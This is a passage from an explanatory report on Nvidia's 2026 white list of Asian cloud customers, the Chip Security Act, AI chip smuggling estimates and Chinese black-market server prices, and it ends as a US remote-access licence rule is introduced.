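The software is optional, which is a large weakness because a smuggler would not install it. Nvidia could require every company on the white list to use it and fail any that refused. Reuters' summary of the July report mentions no such requirement.

A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of verification. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and eight lawmakers from both parties introduced a House version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026.

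The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, and lets the department choose the mechanism. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, quotes the text in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and points out that timed location signals are only one option. Another is a "periodic" inspection, which need not be a surprise. Statements by the company would also be possible, according to Newsroom America. The department could therefore satisfy the law with visits much like those Nvidia already makes, or with statements, which are easier to fake.

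By early December 2026 the bill had not become law, but Congress was considering adding it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). If the measures become law that month, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

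The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, former physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's own representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to questions about this.

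Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection is not neutral evidence. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, independent experts also told Reuters that the technology was readily available, and two sources said that Google's parent company, Alphabet, was using something similar to track its own AI chips. That makes it hard to call the technology "untested", although Alphabet's task is easier because it owns its data centres and doesn't have to track customers who may be trying to deceive it.

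Other supporters of the bill have something to gain from it. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology signed a letter backing it, NBC News reported in an article quoted by Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. The companies argued that the bill would make American chip companies more competitive.

### Would location checks create a back door?

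A back door is a hidden way into a device that lets an outsider spy on it or control it, and a kill switch is a way to disable it remotely. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had a back door, and has since used the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." to argue against adding one.

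The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies in its publication *The Chip Security Act* that the bill expressly rules these features out. On the technical side, a chip only has to sign a random number to answer a landmark server. It does not have to reveal what it is calculating or accept any commands.

This is a good answer to the claim that location verification is itself a kill switch, but some concerns remain. A Chinese company that has lawfully bought H200s would have to trust that the software does nothing else, and any new software that communicates with the outside could contain a flaw that hackers could exploit. The company might also object to an American firm knowing where its chips are, even without a back door. Beijing's complaint is broader. In July 2026 it denounced the plan to add the three measures to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow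 (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Nvidia has a better case against a stricter law that may follow. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that he intended to propose it in 2027. Under that law, an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and could not connect until someone had verified it. A chip that stops working without outside permission has something very close to a kill switch, regardless of what the current bill forbids.

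## What did the cut mean for cloud companies in Asia?

Neoclouds seem to have lost the most. Reuters' *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports* says they in particular failed Nvidia's first review, but gives no reason. Neoclouds are likely to do worse than older companies on most of Nvidia's reported checks.

Most neoclouds are so new that they have no record of buying advanced chips before October 2022, and BIS treats that as a warning sign. A telephone company ordering the same servers can show decades of accounts and a data centre it already runs.

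Ownership is also harder to document for a young company, which has to borrow money or sell shares to buy several hundred million dollars' worth of servers. Every new investor adds another chain of owners for Nvidia to trace. The Next Web warns that an honest operator in Singapore or Malaysia could lose its approval over one shareholder it "cannot easily explain".

Many neoclouds in Southeast Asia also depend on Chinese clients, which was generally legal until the US government restricted remote access in November 2026. Nvidia reportedly set a 51% minimum for non-Chinese business. According to Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026), a Singapore operator told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough other customers, especially outside the United States, and that strict enforcement could force data centres to scale back. However, Radar Digital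 adds that three sources told The Information, a technology news site, that Nvidia was not applying the minimum as a rigid rule.

Two neoclouds, Datasection and Aolani, are examples of the kind of case Nvidia's staff would have had to judge. There is no report that Nvidia removed either company from its list.

### Datasection

Datasection, a Tokyo company then known mainly for data analytics and marketing services, began renting out AI chips in September 2025. By 18 May 2026 it was running 20,180 of them in Japan, Australia and Thailand, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026). Its revenue for the year to March 2026 was 33.6 billion yen (about $217 million), more than ten times the previous year's.

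About 91% of this revenue came through one intermediary, the Tokyo company NauNau Japan. Datasection describes the customer behind NauNau only as one of the world's largest cloud providers, citing a duty of confidentiality. The Financial Times identified the customer as Tencent and put the contracts at more than $1.2 billion (quoted in Zuhair's *China's Tencent Gains Access to the "Banned" NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 AI Chips*). Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, would not confirm or deny this: "I don't say yes; I don't say no" (Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell chips reach China's Tencent via Japanese cloud service*, citing Barron's). Nvidia said the export rules allowed such clouds by design.

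An inspector who interviewed only NauNau would learn little about who was using the chips. Nvidia would need to speak to the company behind NauNau, and Datasection would have to reveal that company's name, which it has withheld from its own shareholders.

Datasection would also have been close to the 51% condition. In May it forecast revenue of 162.2 billion yen for the year to March 2027, including 79.9 billion, or 49.3%, from its existing customer. If that customer is Tencent and Nvidia measures revenue, Datasection would be just over the 49% limit, and its Chinese share the year before would have been far above it. But the condition reportedly applied only to new contracts, so the existing ones would not have breached it.

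New sites could raise or lower the share. Barron's reported that Tencent was a client of Datasection's data centres in Japan and Australia, where the company was expanding. A planned site near Bangkok with 4,696 chips is for a US-based customer, according to Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre*.

Datasection was still receiving Nvidia hardware around the time of the cut. In May it agreed to pay the Taiwanese manufacturer Compal $325 million for servers with 5,080 B300 chips, and by late July the first servers were arriving at its Japanese data centre (Telecompaper's *DataSection deploys Nvidia B300 GPU servers to Japan's first AI data centre*). This is only weak evidence that Datasection passed the review, because Nvidia might have let existing orders go ahead.

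### Aolani

The evidence is better for Aolani, a neocloud founded in Singapore in 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported that it planned to own and run a cluster of 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance to use. The cluster would cost about $2.5 billion, and Aolani told the newspaper it was then operating roughly $100 million worth of hardware. It was not completely clear who was funding the expansion, according to *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* in Tom's Hardware. Nvidia had no objection, as long as Aolani built the cluster in compliance with US export controls.

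A cautious reviewer would have had many questions about Aolani, which was three years old, wanted 25 times as much hardware as it had, and intended to serve a Chinese company. None of this is evidence of wrongdoing, but Megaspeed, which Nvidia had approved, was also a new company with an unexplained source of money.

On 21 September 2026, ten weeks after the Financial Times reported the cut, Aolani (2026) announced a new agreement with Nvidia. It expected to install 22,000 chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, bringing its total to more than 48,000, and said it had been an official Nvidia cloud partner since 2023. Aolani therefore either passed the review or failed at first and later satisfied Nvidia. Either way, its short record and planned Chinese client were not enough to exclude it for good.

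The announcement does not mention ByteDance. Subtracting the 22,000 new chips from the total leaves about 26,000, too few for the cluster the Wall Street Journal described. The plan may have shrunk, or Aolani may not have counted all of it.

### Costs to honest buyers

A company that failed the review might already have leased a building and borrowed money to fill it. Suppose it was waiting for 1,000 B300 chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) gives their rental price in late November as $7.19 per chip per hour. At that price, the chips could earn about $5.2 million in a 30-day month if clients rented all of them all the time. If reapplying took three months, the company would lose up to $15.5 million in revenue while still paying rent and interest.

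A company that was cut would have to guess what to fix, because Nvidia had not published its criteria. The Next Web describes reapplying as the only way back onto the list, so a company removed by mistake would have to ask Nvidia to correct its own error.

Companies that stayed on the list also faced new demands. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in the region now had to register with Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's previously optional tracking software, to become official partners. At the end of the month, Nvidia said it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the software. Faisal, citing The Information, writes that Nvidia was also asking them for lists of their customers and the capacity each needed before it allocated any chips.

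The best account from someone selling to these companies dates from after the US government added its own licence rule. Richard Rudometkin is head of sales at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a regional base in Malaysia. Rudometkin told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that honest customers who had already passed background checks were facing "an entirely new layer of compliance". Rudometkin worried about "vilifying an entire region" but supported safeguards against smugglers, and was willing to adopt Nvidia's software if that helped customers get approval. Rudometkin was complaining about the government's rule, but a company that had just been through Nvidia's review would have had the same reason to complain.

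Analysts in India expected milder effects on companies there. Nvidia's extra checks were reportedly in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, but the analysts said in *New rules of AI chip access* (Singal, 2026) that Indian companies might face them too. The analysts expected purchases to take longer and cost more, but did not expect Nvidia to turn away many legitimate buyers. Devroop Dhar of the consultancy Primus Partners thought small companies would suffer most because they have tight budgets and schedules and fewer staff to handle the paperwork.

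The analysts also thought the Indian government's own AI programme would be largely safe, because it buys through approved suppliers and can easily show where the chips will go. Soumen Mandal of Counterpoint Research said Nvidia saw India as a growth market more than an export-control risk. These were predictions made nine days after the first report, but they fit the general pattern that the same checks burden small private companies much more than large or government-backed ones.

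### What the region had at stake

Malaysia had spent three years attracting data centres with what The Next Web called "cheap land, cheap power, and few questions". Nvidia was now scrutinising its customers more closely, and an AI data centre has little use without chips.

Aolani had committed to about 80 megawatts of data centre capacity for 2026. In October it signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts in Malaysia, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). At 14 kilowatts for a server with eight Blackwell chips, 500 megawatts could power at most about 285,000 chips, and fewer after allowing for cooling. A letter of intent usually leaves both sides free to withdraw, so if Nvidia had stopped supplying Aolani, the landlords could have lost their tenant before building anything.

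Chinese companies were a large part of Southeast Asia's data centre boom, both as tenants and as builders. They had been building there for two years, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. In August 2026 Tencent's cloud business was planning its first group of Malaysian data centres, in Johor (TechNode, *Tencent Cloud plans first Malaysian cloud region in Johor*, 2026). Tencent could not lawfully fill them with Blackwell chips without a US licence, but cloud data centres also run ordinary computing that needs no restricted chips. Malaysia could therefore keep some Chinese investment even if Nvidia refused every Chinese-linked buyer.

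Malaysia had already introduced its own control in July 2025, when its trade ministry announced that anyone sending high-performance American AI chips out of the country, or through it, needed a permit and had to give the authorities at least 30 days' notice. Smugglers would not apply for a permit, but Malaysian prosecutors could charge them for shipping chips without one, and would not have to show that someone had lied to a supplier, as Singapore's prosecutors do in their fraud case. A neocloud that keeps its servers in Johor doesn't need a permit, whereas Nvidia's checks apply to every buyer.

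China's response was restrained. Stan writes that when foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning was asked about the 51% condition in November, she claimed not to know of the report but said Beijing hoped for a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory business environment" for companies from every country.

### Could a rejected company buy elsewhere?

Chinese chipmakers seem unlikely to have gained business from the cut in the short term. The Next Web argues that the cut handed business to any supplier with comparable chips and fewer checks, which increasingly meant Chinese companies. But a technology executive told the Financial Times that China's own suppliers had sold out and that even weaker chips were under consideration, Tom's Hardware reported in July. Chipmakers that could not meet demand in China would have had few chips to spare for Malaysia.

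AMD was a more realistic alternative for some companies. The US ownership rule also applies to AMD's chips, so a neocloud with a Chinese parent would have needed a licence to buy them. But a company that Nvidia had rejected for poor records or too many Chinese clients could lawfully have bought from AMD, if AMD was willing to sell. The consultant Pareekh Jain told Singal that he predicted AMD and Intel would adopt similar checks and Nvidia's approach would become the industry standard. His prediction does not show that either company had changed its procedures.

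There is more evidence about the companies that sell finished servers. Supermicro's compliance staff were already holding suspicious orders in 2025, and in May 2026 Huang said Nvidia hoped that its partners would "enhance and improve their regulation compliance". By 26 November some distributors were refusing to supply any neocloud that rented capacity to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report that Faisal cites. This policy was much stricter than Nvidia's 49% threshold, but it came ten days after the US government announced its rule on remote access, which is a more likely cause than Nvidia's list.

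Chinese tenants had an easier time finding alternatives than the neoclouds did. In October, Tencent reportedly agreed to pay the American company Oracle $7 billion over five years to use about 100,000 AI chips in Southeast Asia (Patrizio, 2026, *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*). If Nvidia cut off a small neocloud because of its Chinese clients, those clients could move to a company of Oracle's size and keep their computing power, while the neocloud would lose its income.

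This lasted only until November, when the US government restricted such rentals and Nvidia reportedly stopped server shipments to four countries in the region. Banks then suspended $500 million in credit for a project linked to ByteDance, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (2026).

### Should a private company decide who may buy?

The main argument for letting Nvidia choose is that it knows its market and can act faster than BIS. It can change its conditions with a few phone calls to its partners, without waiting for a new regulation.

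But Nvidia makes money from the customers it approves. Neoclouds and AI developers bought $47.5 billion of its data centre products in the three months to October 2026, or 44% of the total, according to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026). The largest cloud companies bought the rest, and they are designing their own chips to replace Nvidia's. Because neoclouds are not doing this, Nvidia has a strategic reason to keep them in business.

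Nvidia also has its own money at risk. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* calls Nvidia "something of a central bank" for the companies that are expanding its market. Its agreement with Aolani includes revenue sharing and credit support. Aolani did not publish the terms. If Nvidia receives part of the rental income, it would earn more when Aolani rented chips to ByteDance, while also deciding whether Aolani had too many Chinese clients.

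This conflict of interest can also hurt customers. Demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply, so when Nvidia rejects a small neocloud it can sell the same chips to someone else. If it approves a smuggler, it risks a large fine. Nvidia is therefore safer rejecting any small company that looks doubtful. Rejecting a large partner whose debts it has guaranteed could be expensive, so it has more reason to accept a weak explanation from one. Nobody has shown that Nvidia decided cases this way, but outsiders can't check because the names and reasons are secret.

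BIS publishes the criteria for its validated end-user programme, which weakens the defence Nvidia could make for its secrecy, that smugglers would use published criteria to prepare for the review. Nvidia could also tell a rejected company privately why it had failed, which would reveal little to anyone else.

The secrecy matters more because Nvidia is hard to replace. As Faisal points out, Nvidia decides which neoclouds grow and which stall by how it allocates chips, and it can take back an allocation if a data centre is late. A neocloud therefore has reason to please Nvidia in matters unrelated to China, such as whether to buy a rival's chips. None of the reports accuses Nvidia of using the white list to influence such decisions.

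The Next Web also objects to the government's part in the arrangement, calling the list a "private register" kept for officials who would rather not write it themselves. Even if officials did ask for the list, a rejected neocloud had no official decision to challenge. An independent auditor, of the kind Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit, could review such rejections without making the list public.

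## Did fewer chips reach China afterwards?

Nobody has published an estimate of how many restricted chips reached China in the second half of 2026, so whether Nvidia's cut reduced the flow is unknown. There are estimates for 2024 and 2025, and reports of prices in China since then. By late November 2026, a smuggled server cost about three times as much as in June. The increase shows that chips had become scarcer relative to demand, but not that fewer were arriving.

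### The flow before July 2026

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published one of the first detailed estimates of AI chip smuggling into China in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS reached these figures by using known cases to simulate two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies that buy in bulk and forward part of each order.

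The most thorough recent estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips into China with the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s, the predecessor of the H200, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's total computing power.

Epoch AI reached this figure from both ends of the journey:

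1. For diversion, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports say had gone missing or left for China, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then raised it for cases that nobody had detected. The median was 530,000.
2. For resale, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold in a year, and added an allowance for chips that never passed through a seller. The median was 700,000.
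3. It combined the two sets of simulations, giving more weight to the first.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of all smuggling, most likely about 25%. If 130,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged diversion reached China, the total smuggled would be about 160,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 520,000 at 25%, and 1.3 million at 10%.

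The resale figures are no more certain. For 2025, Epoch AI used a range of 20 to 200 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 4,000 chips, and multiplying the highest gives 2.4 million.

Two cases also make up almost 90% of the alleged diversion: Supermicro, with about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, with 111,000. The Megaspeed figure is based on the gap between the 136,000 chips the company reportedly imported and the about 86,000 that Nvidia found at its sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. It also treats the two cases as separate, but prosecutors connected them in December 2026, so it may have counted some chips twice.

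Epoch AI compares its result with the CNAS study and with an estimate by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk:

| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These three estimates are not independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS. All three indicate that smuggling grew. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is three times its median for 2024, partly because smugglers had begun to carry more powerful Blackwell chips.

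There is also direct evidence of restricted chips in China, though in far smaller numbers. Reuters reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers and found that Chinese organisations were already using the H200, according to NDTV's *Explained* (2025). The review appeared two days after Trump said he would allow H200 sales, so these chips had not come through that exception. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. Private companies do not have to publish their contracts, so 56 is a minimum for one kind of buyer and is little help in estimating the total.

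Customs records suggest much larger quantities. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 100,000 chips at the average price in the Supermicro case. The two customs services may have classified some goods differently, so Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling. Still, this estimate does not depend on guessing how many smugglers escape detection.

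### What a smuggled server was worth

At the end of 2025, a server with eight B300 chips sold for about 4 million yuan ($589,000) in China (TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*) and about $500,000 in the United States (Benzinga's *Nvidia's Forbidden Fruit*). By 30 April 2026, the Chinese price had reached 7 million yuan (about $1 million), compared with $550,000 in the United States, according to The Next Web (2026), which cited a Reuters story based on four industry sources.

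The gross margin on each server had therefore grown from about $89,000 to $450,000. The April margin would total $450 million on an order of 1,000 servers, the size of the one Liaw allegedly arranged through a Japanese company.

The margin also shows how much enforcement a smuggler could tolerate. If the authorities seize some of the servers, the rest have to pay for them:

*Largest share a smuggler can lose = 1 − (purchase price ÷ sale price)*

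At the end of 2025, a smuggler could lose up to 15% of the servers and still recover the purchase price. In April 2026 that share was 45%, and it kept rising. The table uses the American price of $550,000 from April onwards and converts the August to October prices at 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Date | Reported price in China | Gross margin | Largest share a smuggler could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
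| End of 2025 | 4 million yuan ($0.59 million) | $0.09 million | 15% |
| Late April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1.0 million) | $0.45 million | 45% |
| June | More than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $0.55 million | 50% |
| Early August | More than 12 million yuan ($1.8 million) | $1.2 million | 69% |
| September | More than 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | $1.7 million | 75% |
| 10 October | More than 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | $2.0 million | 78% |
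| Late November | $3.0 million to $3.4 million | $2.5 million to $2.9 million | 82% to 84% |

The June price comes from the Financial Times, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The August price is from *B300半年涨三倍*, by the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), and the next two are from *倒卖B300*, in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志). For late November, the top price of $3.4 million is from Stan (2026), *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, and the lower one is from 方 (2026), *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, a Taiwanese summary of South China Morning Post reporting.

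Smugglers have to pay for transport, middlemen and bribes out of their margin, and the mainland charges 13% value-added tax on ordinary imports from Hong Kong. Prison is also a stronger deterrent than losing a server. But by the autumn, a group could have lost three of every four servers and still covered the cost of buying all four.

The Next Web reports that Jensen Huang has argued that smuggled data centres are a dead end because nobody can service or update them. Some buyers still pay five times the American price, so they evidently either disagree or have no better option.

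#### How far to trust the quotes

Most of these are asking prices, and many of the sellers had no stock. Caijing followed a middleman who flew to Shenzhen in August after hearing that 1,000 B300 servers were in stock there. He went to a hotel where the servers' owners were said to be staying and found 40 or 50 other middlemen outside. After two months he had not completed a sale.

Leiphone heard of at least three or four deals in which the stock did not exist. The supposed sellers asked for proof of funds and company documents to learn how much computing power important Chinese companies were buying.

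Contracts for later delivery were much cheaper than servers in stock. On 8 September one dealer showed 财经杂志 a contract for a B300 server at 10.3 million yuan, with delivery in four to eight weeks, while servers in stock sold for more than 15 million that month. Part of the difference reflected the risk that the server would never arrive. If a seller had promised a server for 7 million yuan and the price rose to 13 million before delivery, he could break the contract, pay a 30% penalty of 2.1 million, sell to someone else, and be 3.9 million yuan better off. The middleman said the servers in stock came from contracts broken this way.

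The quotes are therefore a poor guide to what any one buyer paid. The upward trend is more reliable, because several publications with different sources found it.

### Signs of change after July

Buyers found chips harder to get. A former banker who helped build a data centre in Guizhou, in south-western China, told Caijing that she most regretted not buying more servers when they were cheap, and that she now had to beg for them. A large internet company rents all of the data centre's roughly 700 servers, which have H100, H200 and B300 chips and are fully in use.

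By early December, resellers in Shenzhen said they had run out of B300 servers and that buyers who wanted something immediately had to accept an H200, an H100 or the even older A100, according to 方. A week earlier, though, Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported that buyers in Shenzhen only had to ask the right person to find restricted chips. One vendor there said he also sold to Russians and Iranians (Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). The last servers may have sold in between, but it is at least as likely that some vendors were offering servers they did not have.

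Legal supply did little to ease the shortage. Chinese chipmakers had reportedly sold out by July, and Nvidia's licensed H200 shipments lasted only from August to mid-November. Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were starting to move their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips. If Chinese factories can fill those orders, demand for smuggled chips may fall in 2027 whatever Nvidia does.

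The criminal charges that prosecutors in Taiwan and the United States announced between August and December are not evidence of what happened after the cut, because they concern servers ordered before July. Such cases take a year or more to become public, so the first charges over shipments in late 2026 may not appear until 2027 or 2028.

In November, researchers reported signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). This is evidence that Chinese developers used the chips, but they could have rented them in another country. A model released in November may also have been trained on chips that arrived long before the cut.

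#### Ways around the list

The Taiwanese case is the best evidence of how smugglers dealt with Nvidia's checks. According to a press release from the Keelung prosecutors, quoted by 财经杂志, a company that wants to buy B300 servers has to pass Nvidia's review, join its "white list" and declare what it will use them for. If it orders eight or more, the manufacturer has to send someone to inspect the site. The prosecutors' account is independent of the Financial Times' three sources, and it suggests that Nvidia had some form of list before July, since investigators carried out their raids in May.

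The accused allegedly got past all of this. A company posed as the end user and bought servers from Supermicro in three batches. Managers at Nvidia's Taiwan branch and Supermicro's Taiwanese subsidiary helped it, and another firm advanced the money so that the review would not reveal who was paying. The group then set up a company in Japan to pass the servers on.

A dealer in Taiwan told one of the middlemen that she could not export B300s to the mainland herself, but there were other channels. Caijing says these are trading companies that get servers through white-listed firms. If that is right, a shorter list leaves smugglers with fewer firms to recruit, but each of those firms can charge more for its help.

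Site visits have not always prevented smuggling either. In 2024 a broker calling himself William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to require an inspection by Nvidia's staff, but Epoch AI counts the chips as smuggled. Another dealer told Caijing that servers ordered from Nvidia's main distributors had to be switched on in a third country before they were sent through Hong Kong to the mainland. An inspector who visited before they left would find them installed and running.

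These cases show that smugglers had already learned to deal with a list and with inspections, but not that they beat the tougher checks of 2026, because all the dated cases are older.

### Why prices can't settle the question

A higher price means supply has fallen, demand has risen, or both. Suppose smugglers bring in 1,000 servers a month and sell them for $1 million each. If they can bring in only 500, the price will rise. But it could also rise if they brought in 1,300 and Chinese companies wanted 3,000.

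Demand did rise. In the United States, where Nvidia's chips are legal, the rent for a B300 rose 70%, from $4.55 an hour in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026. If the price of a server in China had risen by the same proportion, it would have reached about 6.8 million yuan by October instead of 17 million. The comparison is rough, because rents and purchase prices do not always move together, but it suggests that most of the increase in China had causes specific to China.

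A few very large buyers may have been one of those causes. Leiphone reported in August that a large company in eastern China had been trying to buy possibly more than 10,000 B300 servers, and had told some suppliers not to serve a rival that was also buying heavily. That would be over 80,000 chips, about as many as Epoch AI attributes to the entire Supermicro case. The report relies on unnamed insiders, but even a tenth of that order could move prices in a market where people queue outside hotels for a single server.

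The price of an Nvidia B300 server in China had nearly doubled by April, well before anyone reported the white list. Reuters' sources attributed this to a crackdown on smuggling and strong demand from Chinese technology companies (The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*). In June, the Financial Times blamed the American crackdown and a freeze by Chinese customs on chips that Washington had approved.

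Other products became more expensive at the same time. The price of a server with A100 chips, which are five years old, tripled in about six months to as much as 600,000 yuan. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, went from about 50,000 yuan to 130,000. Nvidia's decisions about who may order new B300 servers can't have had much direct effect on the supply of used A100s. Buyers who could not find a B300 may have turned to older chips, but they would have done so whether Nvidia, the police or Chinese customs had stopped the B300s.

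| Change in 2026 | When | Likely effect on smuggling into China | Likely effect on Chinese prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro charges and Taiwan's raids | March to May | Less | Up |
| BIS guidance on Chinese-owned buyers | 31 May | Possibly more, if these buyers could no longer get chips outside China | Up |
| Nvidia's tougher checks and white list | In the months before mid-July, and since | Less | Up |
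| Beijing's limits on H200 imports | Most of the year | More | Up |
| Limits on renting chips outside China | Autumn | More | Up |
| Growing demand for AI computing | All year | More | Up |

All six changes would raise prices, so the price increase can't show which mattered most. They would affect the number of chips smuggled in different ways, but nobody has measured that number for this period.

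No source isolates the effect of Nvidia's list. Prices rose faster between June and August, but Nvidia had reportedly been tightening its checks for several months by then, so any effect would have appeared gradually, in the same months as the effects of the arrests and raids. By 9 November a B300 "rack", presumably the same eight-chip server, cost $2.8 million (Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). The US government announced its rule on renting a week later, so the rule can't explain most of the increase.

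The list probably made smuggling harder for some groups, since a smuggler whose usual buyer had lost its authorisation had to find another. The criminal cases are a more likely cause of the first price rise than the list, because the rise began before the list was known and people in the trade blamed it on the crackdown. Customs records would be better evidence than prices for the second half of the year. A researcher could repeat Epoch AI's comparison for each country and see whether the gap shrank more in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, where Nvidia had reportedly increased its checks, than in Thailand or Indonesia. Even if it did, smugglers might have moved from one group of countries to the other.

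### The chips that Chinese companies rented

Even if the list had stopped all smuggling, Chinese companies could still have rented chips in other countries, and renting may have been the larger source of computing power. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimates that Chinese companies could have been renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The low end of that range is slightly above Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled by the end of 2025.

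The upper limit is hard to believe. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates all the computing power available to China, including rented chips, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. It attributes most of this to Chinese-made chips and renting, and a smaller part to smuggling and legal purchases.

Leading developers reportedly used both routes. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in the summer that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek, another Chinese company, was building a model with thousands of chips that smugglers had taken out of servers in other countries and carried into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence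 of this and called it far-fetched.

A company that can rent chips in Johor has less reason to pay a smuggler, so renting probably kept Chinese prices lower than they would otherwise have been. In the weeks after the US government announced its rule in mid-November, which made renting abroad harder, the rent for a B300 inside China rose by almost 10%, while American rents, which had peaked in October, were falling.

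The same rule left data centres elsewhere in Asia with chips they had meant to rent to Chinese clients. People in the trade told CNBC that sellers were soon offering thousands of B300s, and the president of one marketplace, GPU Mart, blamed the rule. A new B300 order took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, so there should have been plenty of lawful buyers. But these chips had already passed whatever checks Nvidia made on the first sale, and it is not clear that the white list applied to resales.

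## Why did a government licence rule follow in November 2026?

Nvidia's white list could make chips harder to smuggle, but it was poorly suited to stopping Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries, because this was legal. BIS restricted these rentals in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule also requires a licence for most shipments of advanced AI chips to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia.

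BIS announced the rule on 16 November. Officials had been considering limits on renting since at least August, although the timing suggests a connection with Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier.

### What the rule requires

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Following an executive order, BIS refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", or SI. The rule adds two licence requirements, and a sale can fall under either or both.

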